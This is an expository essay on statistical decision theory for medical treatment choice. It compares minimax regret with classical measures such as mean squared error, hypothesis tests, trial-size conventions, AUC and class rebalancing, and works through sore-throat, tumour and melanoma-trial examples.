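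Ties are a special case of a wider problem. A small sample can yield only a few different estimates, so adding a patient may shift the cut-off to a worse place. This happens with the sore-throat threshold of 0.35, which produces no ties in samples of two or three. With two patients, the doctor prescribes if at least one was infected, since one half is above 0.35, and the maximum regret is 0.056. With three, a single infection gives an estimate of one third, just under the threshold, so she prescribes only if at least two were infected, and the maximum regret rises to 0.088. Randomizing helps here too. If she prescribes in about 55% of the cases in which exactly one of three patients was infected, the maximum regret drops to 0.049, which is lower than with two patients.

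So the plug-in rule can be noticeably worse than the best rule when samples are tiny. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, similarly found that picking the treatment with the better average result in the data comes close to the minimax-regret rule in many cases. With small samples and certain sampling designs, however, the two approaches differ markedly, both in what they prescribe and in how much regret they incur.

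### When one observation is worse than none

A threshold of 1/2 flatters the single observation. For other values of U_B, Manski shows that the plug-in rule with one observation has a maximum regret of

¼ × max[(1 − U_B)², U_B²]

If the doctor ignores the data, she can always wait, with a maximum regret of U_B, or always treat, with a maximum regret of 1 − U_B. She would pick whichever is smaller. At U_B = 1/2, using the data lowers maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.0625. This advantage shrinks as U_B moves away from 1/2, and eventually reverses. The maximum regrets with and without the data are equal at U_B = 3 − 2√2 and U_B = 2(√2 − 1), so using one observation gives a higher maximum regret than ignoring it if U_B is below about 0.17 or above about 0.83.

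The tumour example from the previous section, with U_B at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.10, falls in the second range. If the surgeon operates on everyone, her maximum regret is 0.1 per patient, which occurs when no tumour is malignant. Suppose instead that she looks at one earlier patient and operates only if that patient's tumour was malignant. Her regret is then largest when the true probability of malignancy is 0.55. She will decline to operate in 45% of samples, and each time her patients lose 0.45 on average. Her maximum regret is therefore 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, twice that of operating on everyone.

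The plug-in rule errs by treating the estimate as the true probability. One benign tumour gives an estimated probability of zero, so the surgeon acts as if cancer were impossible. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on all probabilities would move only to an average belief of one third, still far above the 0.10 threshold, and would operate. This does not mean that data are harmful in themselves, since a doctor free to choose any rule could ignore the observation.

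Manski also works out the no-data cases for a doctor who can narrow the range of illness probabilities. Let p_min and p_max be the ends of the range, with the threshold between them. Always waiting has a maximum regret of p_max − t*, and always treating has t* − p_min. If she randomizes, the best probability of treating is (p_max − t*)/(p_max − p_min), and the maximum regret is then

(t* − p_min) × (p_max − t*) / (p_max − p_min)

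For the doctor who hears that the risk is "20 to 40 percent" and whose threshold is 0.35, maximum regret is 0.05 if she always waits and 0.15 if she always prescribes. Prescribing for a random quarter of her patients lowers it to 0.0375, and using the plug-in rule with a sample of 20 cultures would lower it to 0.021. Under the formula, the surgeon who knows nothing about the tumours should operate with probability 0.9, which gives a maximum regret of 0.09, only slightly lower than that of always operating.

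### An upper bound for larger samples

Before computers made exact calculation easy, a researcher might have wanted a formula that holds for any sample size. Manski derives one from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which applies to averages of bounded quantities, such as the share of ill patients in a sample. For any margin δ, the probability that the sample share exceeds the true share p by more than δ is at most exp(−2Nδ²), and the same limit applies to falling short by more than δ.

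The argument splits the samples into two groups. Take a state below the threshold, where the right choice is to wait, and consider first the samples in which the estimate is no more than δ too high. In these the doctor can choose wrongly only if p itself is within δ of the threshold, so the loss cannot be more than δ. In the remaining samples the estimate is too high by more than δ. They have a total probability of at most exp(−2Nδ²), and the loss in each is at most the distance from the threshold to the bottom of the range. States above the threshold work the same way. Putting the two groups together,

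maximum regret ≤ δ + max(t* − p_min, p_max − t*) × exp(−2Nδ²)

This bound holds for every positive δ, so we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. The resulting bound goes to zero as the sample grows, which proves that with a large enough sample the plug-in rule makes almost no harmful mistakes, whatever the true probability.

The bound is a poor guide to actual sample sizes. With a threshold of 1/2, every probability possible and 100 observations, the best choice of δ is about 0.127, which gives a bound of 0.147. The exact maximum regret is about 0.0097, roughly one-fifteenth of that. Getting the bound down to 0.01 would require roughly 38,000 patients, although 100 are enough to keep the exact maximum regret below 0.01.

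The bound is loose mainly because it counts a loss of 0.127 for every sample in the first group, as if a patient population that far from the threshold always received the wrong treatment. But when p is 0.627 and the threshold is 0.5, a sample of 100 leads to the wrong choice less than 1% of the time.

A normal approximation is nearly as quick to use as Hoeffding's bound and much closer to the exact maximum regret. For large samples, it puts the plug-in rule's maximum regret at roughly 0.17 × √[t*(1 − t*)/N], so halving the maximum regret takes four times as many patients. With 100 observations and a threshold of 1/2, the formula gives 0.0085, in line with the exact figure when a coin toss decides ties. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, the approximation is not a guaranteed upper limit, and the awkward cut-offs described above make it too optimistic for small samples. With 20 cultures and a threshold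 of 0.35, it gives 0.018, while the true figure is 0.025.

Early work on treatment choice used bounds of this kind. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, used finite-sample bounds to study minimax-regret choice with data from a randomized experiment, and Stoye later worked with exact values. Manski and Tetenov used Hoeffding's inequalities to find trial sizes large enough to guarantee a chosen ε, but also computed exact minimum sizes for trials of two treatments with success-or-failure outcomes. For the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, Manski recommends exact computation because the bound saves little computation when the data are a simple count.

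## What classical estimation and hypothesis tests measure

Maximum regret depends on the doctor's treatment threshold, but the classical measures do not. An estimate of the share of positive throat cultures gets the same rating whether the next step is an antibiotic or major surgery.

### Mean squared error

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. The variance measures how widely the estimates from all possible samples scatter around their average. The bias is the gap between that average and the true value.

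With 20 cultures and a true infection probability of 0.30, the sample share has no bias and a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 / 20, so its mean squared error is 0.0105. The equal-weights Bayesian of the previous section would estimate (n + 1)/22 from n positive cultures. This estimate averages about 0.318, slightly too high, but it varies less, and its mean squared error is 0.0090.

Yet the doctor would do worse with it in this state, where she should wait. The Bayesian estimate lowers her cut-off from 8 positive cultures to 7, so she wrongly prescribes in 39% of samples instead of 23%, and her expected regret rises from 0.011 to 0.020. (Over all states, the lower cut-off still has the slightly smaller maximum regret.)

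Manski thinks statisticians settled on squared error mostly out of tradition and because it is easy to work with, not because anyone's losses grow with the square of the error.

### Two models and one threshold

The same reversal can occur between two risk models. Suppose the surgeon with a threshold of 0.10 sees two groups of patients of equal size. The true probability of cancer is 5% in one group and 15% in the other, so she should watch the first group and operate on the second. She has two models to choose from.

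| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Mean squared error | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 5% | 15% | | |
| Model 1 predicts | 9% | 9% | 0.0026 | 0.025 |
| Model 2 predicts | 0% | 30% | 0.0125 | 0 |

Model 1's predictions are off by 4 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other, so its mean squared error is the average of 0.04² and 0.06², or 0.0026. Model 2's are off by 5 and 15 points, and its mean squared error is almost five times as large. But with model 1 the surgeon operates on nobody, because the predicted risk of 9% is below her 10% threshold. Each patient in the higher-risk group then loses 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 on average, where 1 is the difference between being healthy and having an untreated cancer. Averaged over both groups, the loss is 0.025 per patient, or 25 per 1,000 patients. With model 2 she treats everyone correctly, even though it predicts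 no risk for half her patients and twice the true risk for the other half.

Model 2 is the better choice at the original threshold, but not at a higher one. If surgery were harder on patients and the threshold were 20%, neither group should have it. The surgeon would then make no mistakes with model 1, but with model 2 she would operate on the higher-risk group and incur an average regret of 0.025.

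### The case for accuracy

Statisticians can defend squared error with a short piece of mathematics. Let p be the true risk of a group and q the predicted risk. A doctor with threshold t chooses wrongly only if t lies between p and q, and then she loses |p − t|. Since t is between the two, this loss cannot be larger than |p − q|. So, whatever the threshold,

regret ≤ |p − q|

An accurate prediction therefore limits the regret of every doctor who uses it. Average regret is also at most the root mean squared error, because the average size of the errors is never larger than that. For model 1 the root mean squared error is 0.051, about twice the regret of the surgeon whose threshold is 10%. The same reasoning applies to estimates that vary from sample to sample. With 20 cultures, the root mean squared error of the sample share is at most 0.112 in any state of nature, so no doctor's maximum regret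 can exceed 0.112. This bound is loose, since the maximum regret at a threshold of 0.35 is 0.025, but it can be used without knowing the threshold.

A second result connects the two measures exactly. Plot the regret against the threshold. It is zero except between p and q, where it forms a right-angled triangle. The base of the triangle is |p − q| and so is its height, so its area is half of (p − q)². The area is also the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives

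squared error = 2 × (regret averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1)

The two models show how this works.

| Treatment threshold | Average regret, model 1 | Average regret, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.015 |
| 7% | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 29% | 0 | 0.070 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over every threshold from 0% to 100%, the regret is 0.0013 for model 1 and 0.00625 for model 2, exactly half of each model's mean squared error. Model 1 has the lower average because model 2's regret is so high at thresholds between 15% and 30%.

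A researcher who doesn't know the true risks can still use this result by comparing each treatment with what someone who knew the patient's illness status would have done. Treating a healthy patient then gives a loss of t, and failing to treat an ill one gives a loss of 1 − t. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains the calculation. If the patient is healthy, doctors with thresholds from 0 up to q treat unnecessarily, and twice their total loss is q². If the patient is ill, doctors with thresholds from q up to 1 fail to treat, and twice their total loss is (1 − q)². Either way, the result is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which forecasters call the *Brier score*. Its average is the mean squared error plus a term, p(1 − p), that is the same for every model, so the two measures rank models the same way in a large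 enough sample.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this way of writing a score to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credits Schervish with a general version in 1989. A score is *proper* if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probability. Schervish's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted average of the losses at different thresholds, so proper scores differ only in their weights. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score, which many machine-learning researchers use to train models, gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

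The weights can matter a great deal. Model 2 has an infinitely bad logarithmic score because it predicts a risk of zero for a group in which 5% have cancer. A doctor with a threshold of one in a million would wrongly leave that group untreated, but the error makes no difference to a surgeon with a threshold of 10%, who wouldn't operate at a risk of either 0% or 5%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that proper scores fairly often disagree about which forecast is better, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one score in general. Schervish's theorem suggests choosing the score whose weights best match doctors' thresholds.

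Manski's remark about tradition is a little unfair to squared error, at least for yes-or-no outcomes, where it measures the average loss of doctors whose thresholds could be anywhere between 0 and 1. That average makes sense for someone building an online risk calculator for strangers whose treatments and preferences she can't know, but less sense for a surgeon who knows her threshold and needs only predictions that fall on the right side of it. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* using *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model can support the best decisions at a given threshold even if it is badly calibrated everywhere else.

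Most real cases fall between these two. A panel may be unsure of the right threshold for a biopsy but sure that it is not 80%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the Brier score for this situation that averages the losses only over a plausible range of thresholds. It responds to an objection by Assel and colleagues (2017) that the ordinary score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. If the range is 5% to 20%, the average regret is 0.0087 for model 1 and 0.0042 for model 2, so model 2 is better by this measure despite its larger squared error.

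### Confidence intervals and the 5% convention

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Dominitz and Manski point out that Wald's theory does not use confidence intervals or standard errors. A doctor can still turn an interval into a treatment rule, for instance by prescribing only if the whole interval is above her threshold. With 20 cultures and a threshold of 0.35, she would prescribe only if at least 12 were positive.

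This amounts to a Neyman-Pearson hypothesis test. The default claim, or *null hypothesis*, is that the antibiotic is no better than waiting, which is true when the infection probability is 0.35 or less. The 5% convention limits the probability of a *Type I error*, which is rejecting a true null hypothesis. Failing to reject a false one is a *Type II error*. When the infection probability is exactly 0.35, 11 or more positive cultures turn up in 5.3% of samples, slightly above the 5% limit, so the cut-off is again 12.

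Manski and Tetenov show that any rule that gives all patients the same treatment is formally a hypothesis test. The test accepts the hypothesis that treatment A is better for samples that lead to A, and rejects it for samples that lead to treatment B. The only exceptions are rules that split patients between the two treatments, for instance by flipping a coin for each patient. The plug-in rule is therefore a test too. Its cut-off of 8 gives a Type I error rate of up to 40%, which no medical journal would accept. But the rate is that high only when the infection probability is 0.35, where the antibiotic and waiting are equally good, so the errors do no harm.

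The quarrel is therefore over which test to use. Expected regret is the chance of an error multiplied by the welfare it costs, and both kinds of error count in the same way. The 5% convention limits the chance of one error, whatever it costs, and leaves the other to depend on the sample size. This table compares the results for the sore-throat doctor:

| Rule | Prescribes if positive cultures out of 20 are at least | Maximum regret |
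|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | 8 | 0.025 |
| 5% test, waiting is the default | 12 | 0.118 |
| 5% test, prescribing is the default | 4 | 0.088 |

With a cut-off of 12, the doctor's worst state is an infection probability of about 54%. If exactly half of her patients were infected, she would wrongly make them wait in 75% of samples, against 13% with the plug-in rule. In the third row, she prescribes by default and waits only when the data strongly favour waiting. If between 4 and 11 cultures are positive, her decision depends on which treatment she happened to choose as the default.

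The doctor's welfare scores already include the harm of an unnecessary antibiotic, which is why her threshold is 0.35. If she also requires significance on the strict test because she is reluctant to give people drugs they may not need, she counts that harm twice.

Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, argues that decision theory should replace hypothesis tests in treatment choice altogether. Many frequentists value tests for other purposes. Spanos (2022), in *Severity and Trustworthy Evidence*, writing about a separate dispute over tests with small samples, is concerned with whether a test gives trustworthy evidence. In his view that depends on valid assumptions about the data, good inference procedures and a large enough sample. A scientist asking whether a drug has any effect may reasonably want strong evidence before announcing that it does, but a doctor has to decide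 what to do for the patient today, even if the decision is to wait.

### How large a trial needs to be

The convention matters most when researchers decide how many patients to enrol in a trial. In the usual practice, described in international guidance for drug trials, researchers pick a difference between the treatments that would matter to patients, set the chance of a Type I error at 5% or less, and enrol enough patients to reduce the chance of a Type II error at that difference to 10% or 20%. The trial's *power*, which is one minus the chance of a Type II error, is then 80% or 90%. Some medical writers call trials with less power scientifically useless, and unethical because they expose patients to risks for nothing.

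In *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*, the published version of their 2015 working paper, Manski and Tetenov (2016) ask instead how many patients a trial needs to keep maximum regret below a chosen limit ε. Their trial gives each of two treatments to the same number of patients, and each patient's outcome is a success or a failure. Nothing is known in advance about either success rate, so every pair of rates between 0 and 1 is a possible state. They compare a doctor who picks the treatment with more successes, flipping a coin for ties, with doctors who switch to the new treatment only if a one-sided test finds it significantly better. The table gives the smallest number of patients per treatment that keeps maximum regret below ε.

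| Limit on maximum regret (ε) | 1% test | 5% test | Pick the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,963 | 3,488 | 145 |
| 0.03 | 879 | 382 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 310 | 138 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 79 | 33 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 35 | 16 | 1 |

To meet the strictest limit, the 5% test needs about 24 times as many patients as picking the treatment with the better result. Under a normal approximation, the test's maximum regret at any given trial size is about five times that of picking the better result, much as in the sore-throat example. Maximum regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to a fifth takes about 25 times as many patients.

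Conventional power calculations also lead to large trials, and they don't control maximum regret. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, a trial needs 309 patients per treatment. If the difference is 10 points, a doctor who relies on the test has an expected regret of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Her regret rises to 0.034 for somewhat smaller differences, because she misses the better treatment more often. If she instead chose the treatment with the better result in the same trial, her maximum regret would be about 0.007.

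The smallest sample sizes in the table may be too small, though. One patient per treatment satisfies ε = 0.15 because 0.15 is a lax limit. If the true success rates are 25% and 75%, a doctor who has seen one patient on each treatment picks the worse treatment a quarter of the time, so her patients' average success rate is 12.5 percentage points lower than if she always picked the better one. A doctor might well want to keep her average loss far below the smallest clinically important difference, which is the value Manski and Tetenov suggest for ε.

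Many trials enrol only patients who meet strict criteria and agree to take part. Manski and Tetenov consider the case in which a trial is uninformative about some fraction of the patients who will later receive the treatment, because no patients like them took part. If that fraction is 5%, their formulas cannot guarantee a maximum regret below 0.05, however many people enrol.

### The melanoma trial

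Manski and Tetenov (2019) applied the method to a real trial, MSLT-II, in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*. The patients had melanoma, a skin cancer, and a biopsy had found cancer cells in a nearby lymph node. Doctors could either remove the remaining lymph nodes in the area or monitor them with ultrasound. Removing the nodes can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling that may make life considerably worse.

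The investigators wanted to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in the share of patients who had not died of melanoma after three years. They calculated that 1,925 patients would give 83% power with a two-sided 5% test, and they enrolled 1,939. Of these, 971 had the surgery and 968 had scans.

Manski and Tetenov set ε at 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085, reasoning that investigators who accept a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference also accept this much regret. They count survival as 1 and death as 0, and subtract 0.2 for lymphedema, a figure they base on a survey of patients. A state of nature now includes the chance of survival with each treatment and the chance of lymphedema after surgery, and they allow every combination of these. They assume that doctors will choose the treatment with the higher average welfare in the trial. They find that 244 patients per treatment are enough, or 488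 in all, about a quarter of the number in the actual trial. The investigators could have used the extra patients to test more treatments.

The result depends heavily on ε. If Manski and Tetenov had followed their earlier suggestion and set ε at the 5-point difference, six patients per treatment would have been enough, ignoring side effects. The value of 0.0085 is much stricter, and also stricter than what the investigators' own method would have guaranteed. By a normal approximation that ignores side effects, a doctor who recommended surgery only after a significant result would have had a maximum regret of about 0.023, even with all 1,939 patients.

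A trial can also have more than one purpose. The ASCO Post's *Overview of the Phase III MSLT-II Trial* reports that cancer had appeared in other lymph nodes within three years in 17.9% of the surgery group and 22.9% of the observation group (P = 0.02). In a trial a quarter of the size, the same difference would have had a P value of about 0.24. Manski and Tetenov could reply that this outcome matters to patients only through survival and quality of life, which their welfare measure is meant to capture. But researchers studying how melanoma spreads would have learned less from the smaller trial. Manski and Tetenov also limit their proposal to trials that help clinicians choose between treatments already in use, and accept that trials for drug approval may be different because regulators have to consider the law and the incentives of the companies running the trials.

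### Other views on trial size

Some critics of the convention don't rely on maximum regret. In *Current sample size conventions*, the biostatistician Bacchetti (2010) rejects the demand for 80% power as arbitrary and harmful. He recommends, among other things, asking how much the extra information from a larger trial would be worth. But he regards estimates and confidence intervals as a study's most important results, whereas Wald's theory doesn't use the intervals. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* describes a trial whose investigators had chosen its size by the conventional rules. The treatment saved money and improved health. When the researchers reduced the sample, the difference in the main outcome became less likely to be significant, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. This is a single case, and a favourable one, because the treatment was better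 on both cost and health.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, accept regret as a criterion but doubt that its average is the right measure. Suppose a trial of a new treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures, and the treatment is worth using if successes outnumber failures. A doctor who follows the data will give it to everyone. If one of those successes had been a failure, she would have given it to no one. Averaging regret over samples hides this instability and the risk of a large loss from one unlucky sample.

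They propose averaging the square of regret instead, which penalizes rules that occasionally go badly wrong. The best rule then usually treats only part of the population, and that share rises with the strength of the evidence. In the example, it would treat 54% of patients, or 46% if one outcome had been different. Its average regret is higher, at 0.21 in one of their simulations compared with 0.16 for a planner who follows the data. But that planner has a 16% chance of the largest possible loss, while their rule has only a 1.4% chance of a loss close to that size.

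By this standard, a doctor who picks the treatment with the better result needs nearly 40% more observations to match their rule's worst case. That is much smaller than the 24-fold increase that Manski and Tetenov found for doctors who wait for statistical significance.

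## What accuracy on test samples measures

Many machine-learning researchers score a fitted model on a test sample instead of using significance tests or power calculations. Breiman, the statistician who argued hardest for this practice, learned it as a consultant. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001) describes two of his projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one, he tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from over 450 weather measurements. He fitted regressions to five years of data and tested them on the next two, but they raised too many false alarms and the project failed. In the other, he tried to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra. He built a decision tree from a random 25,000 of 30,000 compounds and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

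When a researcher splits the data at random, the training and test cases come from the same population, so the test measures how well the model predicts more cases from that population. Breiman's ozone test used data from later years than the training data, so it could also have exposed a change in the relationship between weather and ozone.

### Cross-validation and competitions

A hospital with records on only 1,000 patients may not want to set many aside for testing. Its researchers can instead use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they fit ten models, each to 900 patients, and average the models' errors on the 100 patients left out of each fit. They then usually fit the model again to all 1,000 patients, and the hospital uses this final version, which nobody has tested on new patients.

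The hospital would like to know the error of the model it is about to use. For linear regression fitted by least squares, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation gives a better estimate of the average error of the models that the same method would produce from other training samples of the same population. Under the textbook assumptions for linear regression, and for given covariates, the estimate is statistically independent of the actual error of the hospital's model. If an unlucky set of outcomes had produced an unusually poor model, cross-validation would not reveal this. The distinction matters most when the model has many covariates for the number of patients. With few covariates and many patients, the two errors are nearly equal.

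Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation are too narrow. They simulated 90 patients with 1,000 covariates, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. The usual formula treats the patients' errors as independent, but each patient helps to fit the models that predict the others. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, a version that takes more computation but gives intervals with close to the intended coverage.

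A separate test sample avoids these difficulties as long as the researchers use the tested model without refitting it to all the data. The model is then fixed before the test, and each test patient is a new trial of it.

In a prediction competition, the referee also hides the test data, so entrants cannot adjust their models to fit them. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, wrote in a comment printed with Breiman's article that analysts in industry and universities sometimes look at the test sample while tuning a model, which biases the result.

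Even when teams cannot see the test data, the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose 50 teams enter models that each have a true error rate of 20%, and a referee scores them on 1,000 cases. If the models err independently, the winner's measured error rate will be about 17% by chance alone. With 10,000 cases, it would be about 19%. Real entries tend to err on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner's published error rate is still likely to be too low. Dominitz and Manski similarly worry that researchers publish the tests that went well and so encourage doctors to adopt some algorithms too early.

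### The misclassification rate and predictive values

The surgeon of the previous section has two equally large groups of patients, with cancer risks of 5% and 15%. Her threshold for operating is 10%, so she should operate only on the higher-risk group. A researcher who predicts cancer whenever the risk is above one half would predict it for nobody and be wrong for 10% of patients. If the surgeon's correct decisions were counted as predictions, they would be wrong for 45% of patients, because she would miss the 5% of the lower-risk group who have cancer and operate needlessly on the 85% of the higher-risk group who don't.

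By this score, never operating is much better than the best possible policy. The misclassification rate counts a needless operation and a missed cancer equally, although her threshold of 10% implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad. If the researcher counted each missed cancer nine times, the ranking would reverse.

The rate is also easy to misread when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time.

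*Predictive values* come closer to what a doctor needs. The positive predictive value is the share of patients flagged by the model who turn out to be ill, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who turn out to be healthy. If the model flags the surgeon's higher-risk group, these are 15% and 95%. The surgeon should compare the 15%, which is the flagged patients' probability of cancer, with her 10% threshold. Because 15% is higher, operating on the whole flagged group is better than operating on none of them, even though 85% of them don't have cancer. Among the unflagged patients, 5% have cancer, which is below the threshold, so she should wait.

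Comparing the positive predictive value with a surgeon's threshold for operating can mislead when the flagged patients differ in risk. Suppose half of them have a risk of 28% and the other half a risk of 4%. The positive predictive value is 16%, and operating on all of them is better than operating on none, but the low-risk half would be better off waiting. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers report predictive values without considering the patients' welfare, or what would have happened with other samples or in other states of nature. A surgeon who knows her threshold can correct the first omission by taking her patients' welfare into account.

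### The area under the curve

The most common score for clinical models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which does not depend on any one cut-off. For each possible cut-off, *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whose predictions are above it, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whose predictions are below it. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a useless one has an AUC of 0.5.

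The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every prediction by ten doesn't change it. Here are three sets of predictions for the surgeon's patients.

| Predictions | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | AUC | Surgeon operates on | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 5% | 15% | 0.64 | Higher-risk group | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0% | 30% | 0.64 | Higher-risk group | 0 |
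| Model 3 | 0% | 3% | 0.64 | Nobody | 0.025 |

Models 2 and 3 rank the patients identically, and no model that uses only a patient's group can have a higher AUC. But model 2 predicts a 30% risk for the higher-risk group, which is above the surgeon's threshold, and model 3 predicts 3%, which is below it. With model 3, she leaves that whole group untreated and loses 25 per 1,000 patients, the same as with model 1.

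An analyst could fix model 3 by rescaling its predictions to match observed cancer rates, or the surgeon could lower her threshold to, for example, 2%. A model that ranks patients badly is harder to fix, because rescaling cannot correct the ranking. The AUC therefore measures how useful a model might become after correction. A doctor who uses the predictions uncorrected also needs them to fall on the right side of her threshold.

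### Rebalancing rare outcomes

When a disease affects only 1% of patients, many algorithms predict "healthy" for almost everyone. Researchers often respond by balancing the training data. They may discard healthy patients until the two groups are the same size (random undersampling) or duplicate ill ones (random oversampling). SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) instead creates artificial patients whose characteristics lie between those of real ill patients. Dominitz and Manski describe SMOTE as a prominent approach that has no theoretical foundation.

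Among the surgeon's patients, 10% have cancer, so there are nine healthy patients for every ill one. To balance the data, the researcher keeps one healthy patient in nine, which multiplies the odds of cancer by nine in each group. The apparent risk rises from 5% to 32% in the lower-risk group and from 15% to 61% in the higher-risk group. The ranking and the AUC are unchanged, but a surgeon using these figures with a threshold of 10% would operate on everyone.

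Some researchers apply a cut-off of one half to the balanced predictions, which amounts to treating everyone whose original risk is above the average. In this example, that cut-off separates the groups correctly, because a balanced risk of 50% corresponds to an original risk of 10%, which happens to be the surgeon's threshold. If only 2% of patients had cancer, the surgeon would be operating on people with a 3% risk, even though surgery is no less harmful when the disease is rarer.

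van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the three methods on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, of whom 20% had a malignant one. They fitted models to four-fifths of the women, using age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it, and tested them on the rest. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without balancing. The original data gave well-calibrated probabilities, but the balanced data gave odds of cancer that were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. This is what the arithmetic leads one to expect, since the training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one. A woman whose real risk was 10% would have been told about 32%.

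At a cut-off of one half, the models detected only about 30% of the cancers without balancing and 69% to 75% with it, but balancing also produced many more false alarms. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results from the original model by lowering its cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. They also measured net benefit, which weighs needless treatments against necessary ones. At thresholds of 30% and above, using the models trained on balanced data had a lower net benefit than treating nobody.

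These were logistic regressions with a handful of predictors, and more flexible algorithms might have behaved differently. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, checked ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with models that included gradient-boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. The outcome occurred in 1.85% of cases in one data set, on low blood sugar in intensive care, and in 35% in another. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. None of the three balancing methods improved the AUC, which fell on average by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The Brier score is twice the average loss over all treatment thresholds, so balancing raised the average loss per patient by 0.015 to 0.040 for doctors whose thresholds could be anywhere from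 0 to 1.

### Breiman's criterion and its critics

Breiman trusted test samples partly because he thought statisticians checked their assumptions badly. He estimated that 98% of them began by assuming that an equation of a certain kind had produced their data. When he simulated data with seven variables and moved the true relationship further and further from a straight line, the standard tests did not reject the straight line until the departure was extreme. Several quite different models may also fit equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the best, even though they differ on which variables matter.

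Breiman concluded that a model's accuracy in predicting the cases of a test set is "the criterion for how good the model is". He gave a short argument for this, although Manski complains that he merely asserts it. Breiman argued that nature turns a patient's characteristics into an outcome by some unknown process and the model turns the same characteristics into a prediction, so the closer the prediction is to the outcome, the better the model imitates nature. He also compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, on ten data sets. The forests made fewer errors on all ten. Their error rate was 3.4% against 12.4% on a letter recognition data set, but the gain was only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a set of diabetes records.

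In his comment on the article, the statistician David Cox accepted, somewhat against his inclinations, that a black box might predict better than a model of the underlying process when new cases are much like those in the data, as in short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But he wrote that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the future course of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in Britain or the effect on American cancer rates of using 10% fewer medical X-rays. Such predictions, he argued, become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process. Breiman agreed with this point.

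Breiman stated one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski think he must also have meant that this is the distribution for which people want predictions. They say that researchers since then have often worked without even the assumption he stated.

Efron wrote in 2001 that numerical experiments without theory are "prone to faddish wandering", and that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers work harder at tuning the new ones. Efron (2020) made a similar complaint about prediction contests. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, were less worried. They saw a continuum between the old methods and the new, and thought each could improve the other.

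Hoadley, the credit-scoring analyst, supported Breiman but had two complaints. One was that a test sample is usually drawn at random from the present population, while customers and their habits change. For this reason, his company rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. The company also had evidence that the problem need not be serious. Hoadley had built an unusually large scorecard with 162 weights, only one of which was statistically significant. He tested it on the usual test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later, and it beat a smaller, more traditional scorecard on all four.

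Hoadley's other complaint was close to Manski's. A bank whose staff can check only 0.5% of transactions for fraud cares about how much money those checks save, and the model with the fewest misclassifications may not save the most. Hoadley wanted algorithms that maximize the money saved on new cases. So a researcher can accept Breiman's test samples but reject his measure of accuracy, and score the model on held-out cases by the results of the decisions it leads to.

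### What a thousand test patients can establish

Dominitz and Manski go much further than Hoadley. They write that tests of this kind "cannot yield generalizable lessons". Manski had earlier written that a test sample, by its nature, provides no lessons beyond the particular test performed.

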